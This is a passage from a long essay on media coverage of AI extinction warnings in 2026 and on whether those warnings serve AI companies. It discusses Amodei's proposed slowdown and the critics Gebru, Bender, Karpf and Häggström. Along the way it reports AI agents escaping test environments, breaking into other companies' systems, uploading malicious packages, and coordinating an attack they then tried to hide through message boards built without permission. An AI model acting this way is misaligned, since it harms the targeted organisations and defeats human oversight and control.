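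Agreement from inside the company seems to have mattered more. When an employee resigns with a warning, the employer can usually say nothing and let people assume the employee was disgruntled. Hubinger's agreement made that impossible. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from current employees more shocking than the resignation, though his title turns a forecast into a threat. But many insiders also backed the July letter. The difference may be that Hubinger wrote "AI could kill all humans!", which anyone can understand, while the letter asked for tools. Leike's post was also milder. Lichtenberg calls it "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the line he quotes is about "safety culture" losing out to "shiny products" and doesn't mention anyone dying.

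Lichtenberg considers public unease the most important factor. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not a political issue. By September 2026, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. In other polls, at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area. Opinion had turned in February and March, when Sharma resigned, so his warning came slightly too early to benefit from the shift.

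Lichtenberg's explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the order of events. A person can object to a data centre because of the electricity bill without being more inclined to believe that AI could cause extinction. If Lichtenberg is right, the usual distraction claim has the relationship backwards in this case, because anger about a present-day harm helped a warning about extinction spread.

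Luck may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. A minor accident, such as which account shares a post first, can start the process. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the gap between Coxon's 169 million views and Sharma's one million is not a reason to believe Coxon over Sharma or to doubt that the world is in peril.

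Politicians also reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Their reactions gave reporters a second story, which kept Coxon in the news after his first posts were no longer new.

### Who is treated as an expert

In Prospect on 7 October, Philip Ball finds it odd that a "junior researcher" could start a global panic. He complains that journalists hardly examined where the claims came from because they assumed that "since these are the people making the technology, surely they know best". He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who was dismayed by "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". People from the industry count as experts whether they promise a golden age or predict a disaster, and their critics have to argue on the industry's terms.

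The descriptions of Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, partly support this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called him "a current Anthropic employee", Forlini called him the company's "head of alignment" and Stanciuc called him "a serving executive". Ball called him and Coxon "mere foot soldiers". Readers will give his 10% estimate more weight the more senior he sounds, but we can learn little from his seniority about how he arrived at it.

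Hubinger has relevant expertise. He tests whether models can deceive the people who train them, and he may know about systems the public hasn't seen. But Bender has a good case that this expertise doesn't make him an authority on how governments would respond to an escaped model, or how hard it would be to kill eight billion people. Reporters rarely called a biosecurity specialist or a power-grid engineer, who might know more about those questions.

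Ball goes too far when he describes extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. He himself cites earlier warnings from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI products. He is also a little unfair about the lack of scrutiny, since The Wall Street Journal had reported by 17 September that Coxon spent his formative years in London's rationalist subculture.

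Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, discussed that report on the site the same day in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*. He admits he lacks the background to judge the dangers of AI. He considers the popular forms of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas", and it gives him pause that so many people who fear extinction hold them. But he warns that we can't conclude from their absurdity that "AI is fine".

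Three weeks later, in Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, Marshall considered whom to trust instead. If the believers aren't reliable, he wrote, it isn't clear who is. A friend had sent him a report from the RAND Corporation, a think tank that he describes as closely tied to the US government and military. The report advised making sure that new systems are safe before building or releasing them, and letting publicly accountable institutions share in the decisions. Marshall found this advice sensible, though he didn't understand many of the report's assumptions about existential risk. RAND has its own interests and habits of thought, so its claims need checking too. Marshall's approach is still better than most, because he judged the proposals separately from the people who made them.

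### Evidence, and words like "rogue"

The angriest criticism is from Karl Bode (2026), who accuses reporters in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* of repeating "doomsday gibberish" for which Coxon and others had provided "zero evidence". He objects that The New York Times presented Coxon's resignation as a brave "rebellion", and that the press ignored pollution, harm to workers and artists, and the automation of systems that were already failing people. Bode thinks such coverage suits news organisations because they can attract readers with stories about the apocalypse without challenging anyone powerful.

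The complaint about missing harms fits the five reports in the table. Coxon also produced no documents, as Forlini and Lorenz both pointed out. But Bode misdescribes the claim that needed proof, saying Coxon's main concern is that software "has gone sentient". The warnings that reporters quoted were about what AI can do and whether people can control it. Bode also ridicules the idea that software has "slipped its leash", though OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had got out of test environments and into other people's systems.

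Some of Bode's attacks on Coxon are also weak. He stresses Coxon's four months at Anthropic and ignores his longer period at OpenAI. He complains that no journalist asked how Coxon had voted, but Coxon is British and may not have had a vote in American elections. Bode has a better point about Coxon's appearance on Fox News, where Coxon agreed with President Trump that "global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed". Because Coxon asks the public to trust his judgement about the danger from AI, he can expect questions about his judgement of climate change.

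Not all the first reports were credulous. Coxon had claimed that "no other human activity" was as dangerous as building AI. Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* immediately replied that a list of dangerous activities would have to include greenhouse gas emissions and an ongoing war involving a country with a huge nuclear arsenal.

In September the AP warned journalists that "artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand". It told them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and who could be affected. Anika Collier Navaroli's column in Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, supports this advice. Navaroli had lost count of stories about AI agents "going rogue", a phrase that Huamani's report for the AP had used. Navaroli objects to such language because it lets companies avoid blame,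 the same reason Gebru and her co-authors gave in 2023 for objecting to "digital minds".

The guidance would have improved many stories about the break-ins. "OpenAI's models went rogue" makes the software the culprit. "OpenAI tested its software's hacking skills without containing it properly, and the software broke into another company" is more informative and leads readers to ask who approved the test. A reporter who followed the advice about the people affected would also have had a reason to call Hugging Face.

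But describing AI agents in careful language doesn't make them less dangerous. Navaroli compares the agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by working out that the password needed only a surname and a room number. Navaroli writes that this was not superintelligence, just a child with "good pattern-recognition skills and a ton of motivation". Someone who fears AI extinction could agree and reply that they worry about software that can do the same to a bank. The argument about badly specified goals also doesn't depend on saying that a system "wants" anything.

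### Whether a fear is news

Axios defended its coverage while conceding that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". Its editors thought that readers, especially members of Congress, needed to know what the people building AI feared. They had spoken to dozens of people at AI companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". Because those people see models before the public does, the editors thought it would be "reckless not to take them seriously".

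This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the press should have ignored Coxon. If a safety lead at an aircraft manufacturer wrote that its next plane might well crash and that the company had no plan to prevent this, editors would report the warning before any crash. Hubinger's post is enough to establish that he holds this view, and reporters can cover that without endorsing it. Some critics suspect that the companies profit from such warnings, which would be a reason to report the suspicion alongside the warning rather than leave both out.

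An editor who dismissed the fear as science fiction and refused to report it would also have had to judge the evidence and conclude that the risk was negligible. Bode's flat statement that the doomsday story was "not true" is as much a claim about AI as Hubinger's 10%. Forlini's demand for "receipts" suits an accusation of misconduct better than a forecast, because nobody can document an event that hasn't happened.

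The reply's main weakness is that a forecaster can still give reasons. Taking insiders seriously should include asking how they know. Hubinger could have explained the basis for his estimate, which steps towards extinction he thought most likely, and what would make him lower the figure. The three reports in the table that give his estimate all took it from his post on X, and none includes his answer to any of those questions.

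## Do extinction warnings serve the AI companies?

Four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive called for slower AI development, and the heads of its main rivals agreed within hours. Critics of the industry were suspicious because the executives were calling their own products a threat to humanity while raising enormous sums to build them. If extinction warnings are good for business, we have reason to be wary of them when they come from a company, but not to assume they are false.

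### What the executives asked for and what their companies did

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development without asking anyone to stop training models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He wanted each leading company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

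*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman agreed at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis had called the direction correct by evening. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he promised to let evaluators in and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law. Neither report mentions a commitment from Musk's company.

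OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The pause was therefore a response to a particular failure and not simply a result of Altman's promise.

Anthropic brought in evaluators and went public in November. Less than two weeks later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident forced the delay. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic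 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

These steps are real but small. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic has adopted less than a quarter of the wait he thinks every company should observe. Outsiders also can't easily judge the six weeks, since only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started.

### The critics' case

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, a column for The Intercept, Natasha Lennard (2026) argues that, whatever tech executives believe, warning of extinction gives them "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the damage that AI already does. She finds the timing of the warnings suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She adds that the people who profit from AI are also likely to profit from investment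 in AI safety.

Timnit Gebru made a broader case in several interviews that autumn. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that tech leaders talk up superintelligence "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems", and lobby to police themselves so that nobody can hold them "liable through existing laws". WIRED used her phrase "meant to distract us" in the headline of another interview. In Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she said the warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

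Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin" in a passage from their book, quoted in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026). They write that both groups believe that AI's development is inevitable, that the result will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will be beneficial if we make the right choices.

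This describes Amodei well. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and that if careful companies don't build it, authoritarian states will. It doesn't fit Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who deny that anyone has to build superintelligence and are campaigning to prevent it. Bender and Hanna's coin metaphor therefore fits the heads of the companies but not some of the people most frightened of what those companies are doing.

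Critics combine four claims that need different evidence: that the warnings are insincere, that they advertise the product's power, that they steer regulation in the companies' favour, and that they divert scrutiny from data centres, weapons and labour. Sincere warnings can still have the last three effects, and a warning might be true even if the person giving it doesn't believe it.

### Whether the executives mean it

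Some of the executives voiced these fears long before they had AI products to sell. Gebru herself remembers asking Musk in 2015 why he worried more about AI than about climate change, and he answered that climate change would not kill everyone but AI could. Altman was also writing about this danger in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei traces his work on AI's risks to 2016, well before Anthropic existed.

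These early statements make it unlikely that the executives invented the fear to sell chatbots, but they don't show that the same men have never exaggerated it since, or used it when it suited them. Better evidence comes from people who expected to lose money by speaking. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, though he kept some in OpenAI. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after Piper's story.

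Piper's reporting is good evidence against the view that employees' warnings are part of a sales campaign. A company that saw its staff's fears as free advertising would have little reason to threaten people who might voice them. It might still want to control how and when they did so, but OpenAI didn't choose Kokotajlo's warning.

Gebru's account of the stock-market listings is harder to test. She told Gil Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been "amping up this rhetoric" because they were about to go public, and that "now they're using it as an excuse not to IPO". Either claim might be true, but together they explain both listing and postponing, so neither decision could count against her theory. She would need something more specific, such as an internal plan to attract investors with the warnings, or evidence that OpenAI had postponed its listing for a different reason.

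Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of tech executives, makes a more careful criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes that Amodei means what he says, though he doesn't extend this trust to Altman or Musk. But he argues that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing. The company went public two months later. Evidence of Amodei's sincerity doesn't rebut this criticism, because people often act on sincere beliefs only when doing so requires little sacrifice.

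Others doubt the believers because they sound so calm. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) accepts that safety researchers are sincere but finds it peculiar that they use dry, careful language to discuss a 10% or 20% chance of dying. Wennerberg argues that most people with such a belief would be frantic. But surgeons also speak calmly about operations that might kill the patient, and researchers would hardly be more persuasive if they screamed.

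### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a product's exaggerated claims. For instance, someone who condemns an online advertising system for controlling people's minds has accepted the seller's claim that it works extremely well. Similarly, a warning that Anthropic's models may soon outwit humanity could make them sound worth buying. Quartz noticed this in a January 2026 essay by Amodei that used the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times, reading it as both a threat assessment and "a positioning statement".

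The suspicion is now common in newsrooms. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on Silicon Valley's subcultures, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask, "But isn't it just marketing?" She thinks this suspicion has become a bias of its own, and blames the years when reporters believed too many promises about cryptocurrency. She recommends asking academics, officials, both political parties and independent experts as well as companies. A danger they agree on, as many do about AI's use in cyberattacks, is probably not hype.

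The evidence from share prices is mixed. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell in September as the warnings spread. That fall counts against the idea that fear of extinction reliably raises the value of AI companies. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, after Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait. The rise suggests that investors don't mind a modest slowdown, and may have found Amodei's plan reassuring. But many things move share prices, and one morning's trading doesn't show why people bought. A proper test would compare Anthropic's shares with those of other AI companies after a series of warnings.

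OpenAI played down its agents' break-ins over the summer, which a company trying to advertise its software's frightening power would not do. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in The Nation, recounts that OpenAI acknowledged its agents' attack on a German wiki only after Reuters had reported it. The agents also got into RubyGems, a widely used store of code. Researchers said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, but OpenAI insisted that the actions were "benign". Stories about disobedient agents also give businesses a reason to hesitate before buying, because a business choosing accounting software wants a program that does what it is told.

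Vinsel's term applies only if the claims are exaggerated, so critics who use it also have to show that AI is weaker than the companies say. Bender and Hanna wrote in their book that evidence for the doomers' scenarios was thin or "even nonexistent". Nobody has seen an AI come close to killing everyone, so their claim is still fair in that sense, but it is out of date if it means that AI can't carry out long tasks or coordinate an attack. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models now succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

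Gebru's description of the systems as unreliable has more support. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, including on slightly altered versions of a question, they averaged only 86%, a gap that should concern a hospital or a court.

But a powerful system can be dangerous even if it is unreliable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were faulty in a way that should trouble Gebru, since nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei fears a system with the same faults and greater abilities. Gebru treats "faulty" and "superintelligent" as competing descriptions, but a system could have serious faults and still be better than people at hacking.

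David Futrelle's article is a reply from the left to those who dismiss the danger. He relies mainly on what AI systems have done rather than on their makers' predictions. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed one such case. Outside researchers found in a 91-page report that some 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had planned the Hugging Face attack together and tried to cover it up, using message boards they had built without permission. Futrelle accepts that the agents felt nothing and showed no superhuman intelligence. He concludes that people should be afraid and "regulate aggressively", a message AI companies would have little reason to fund.

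His argument is weaker when he quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's researchers, who wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is an impression, and nobody knows how much harder the rest would be. The attack shows that agents can work together against their makers' wishes, but not that they could defeat governments determined to stop them.

### Who would gain from the rules

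Gebru calls the companies' requests for rules "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the regulation meant to restrain it. David Sacks, who wants much less regulation than she does, used the same phrase on 12 September. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". By his test, Anthropic's six-week delay counts in its favour, although a delay that short is weak evidence.

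The companies also disagree about which rules they want. In 2024 OpenAI opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk that Gavin Newsom later vetoed. Anthropic gave the bill guarded support after asking for amendments that weakened it, and Musk backed it. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes a similar split over the September slowdown. If talk of extinction were a joint plan to get convenient laws, the companies would probably agree on what the laws should say.

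Amodei's position on liability is nearly the opposite of what Gebru attributes to him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that regulation "should not weaken" existing tort liability and that obeying a new AI law should not protect a company from being sued. He also wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stronger laws than Congress does. Gebru gave her interview two months before this essay, and her charge may still be right about other executives. These public statements also don't show whether Anthropic's lobbyists ask for the same things in private.

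Karpf accepts that Amodei's proposals sound appealing but says they "all benefit Anthropic". His main example is evaluators. Requiring every company to adopt a practice Anthropic already follows would cost its rivals more than Anthropic. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would be independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator working beside its staff for a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check Enron's books.

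METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has shown that outsiders can embarrass a company that invites them in. OpenAI asked for the investigation that revealed how large the Hugging Face attack was. But OpenAI could have refused, and Karpf argues that bank supervision is effective because the government requires banks to admit supervisors. Amodei now wants a law that requires evaluators, which answers part of this objection. The law would still need to settle who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them and how soon they may take a job at a company they have checked.

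Company interest shows most clearly in what Amodei doesn't ask for. He calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and he supports three bills that are meant to hold back China's AI industry and would also hamper Anthropic's foreign competitors. He has reasons for both positions that don't depend on profit, since he thinks AI can be made safe, will save lives, and would be led by China if American companies stopped. But someone who shared his fears and didn't run an AI company might well ask for stronger measures.

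Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who believes the existential risk is severe, does ask for more. After the September essay, he compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said that Amodei proposed slowing to 50 when he needed to stop. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he says he should have written 85 instead of 50. He supposes that AI, once it can improve itself, might need six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, in which case a 14-day wait after each would add only 84 days. Stopping, the most natural policy for people who believe the risk is severe, would therefore be very bad for the companies, and they have chosen a much milder policy.

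This is the best-supported part of the critics' case, though it concerns the proposed remedy more than the fear of extinction. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, reports that AI leaders had already endorsed Hassabis's proposal for a body to test the most advanced models. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid "a crackdown that's not on its terms". Legislators can take the warnings seriously without letting the AI leaders who issue them write the regulations.

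### Data centres, weapons and labour

Lennard's claim about convenience is easy to accept. An executive would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than wastewater from an existing data centre. Near the start of his September essay, Amodei lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among AI's serious risks. The list doesn't include pollution, surveillance or the treatment of people who label data.

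But a warning can be convenient without changing what anyone pays attention to. Lennard would need to show that data centres, for example, faced less opposition after the executives spoke than they otherwise would have. The available evidence doesn't suggest this. In October, more Americans than before told Pew they expected AI to harm the environment. Members of Congress reacted to the warnings by asking to stay in session and act on AI, which brought the industry more scrutiny, though not necessarily of its data centres.

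The timing also has another explanation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR's researchers published their report in late August, and Coxon resigned in September. Amodei cites the attack as one of his two reasons for writing. Data centres may have made the public more willing to listen, but these events can explain why executives were talking about dangerous agents that month without any plan to distract people from data centres.

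In the January essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed, Amodei also named AI companies themselves as one of the sources of danger. Karpf would reply that it is much easier to admit having too much power than to give it up.

Alex Turner's resignation from Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons is awkward for both the critics and the companies. Turner, a safety researcher, ranks the risk of extinction higher than the risk from such weapons. If fear of extinction blinded people to military uses of AI, Turner would probably have stayed. The resignation shows that someone who worries more about extinction can still give up a job over weapons, but one case can't show how most people with that fear behave. Many safety researchers have kept their jobs at companies that seek defence contracts, and critics could reasonably ask them what they would resign over.

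### Coalitions and where they split

By mid-2026 people with different complaints about AI were working against the same companies. Sun's list includes environmentalists who oppose data centres, trade unions that fear job losses, defenders of states' rights who don't want Congress to overrule state laws, and social conservatives who dislike AI companions. Some politicians take up both existential risk and other harms. Senator Bernie Sanders, a longstanding critic of corporate power, wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. He has also hosted a panel on existential risk with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

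Each side has members who dislike the alliance. Bender and her co-authors mock "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions", which join Sanders to Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and say that policymakers who fear an apocalypse have fallen for "the narrative of Big Tech". Some people in the safety community worry that joining a campaign against data centres would distract from the biggest risks, just as AI ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction is a distraction. Sun sees a real danger of wasted effort but thinks that a broad political movement could exist alongside precise policies. There is also a social gap between the two groups. At a talk by the tech critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed.

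These groups can agree on many policies without agreeing about extinction. A union and a safety campaigner can both want evaluators whom a company can't dismiss, protection for whistleblowers, and the right to sue when AI does damage. Blocking a data centre would please both a neighbour worried about the water supply and someone who fears extinction and wants less computing power for training. They would stop agreeing if the company offered to recycle its water or moved the building to another state, because that would address only the neighbour's concern.

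The most serious split could come over what Congress offers the states in return for a federal law. Mowshowitz, a believer who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate", insists that states must keep the power to regulate the most advanced models. But he thinks Congress could overrule them on what he calls ordinary questions, "such as content labeling, deepfakes or child safety". Such a bargain could protect state laws on catastrophic risk while overriding those on present-day harms. This could happen without any executive lying about extinction, and a believer who had never worked for an AI company could support it in good faith.
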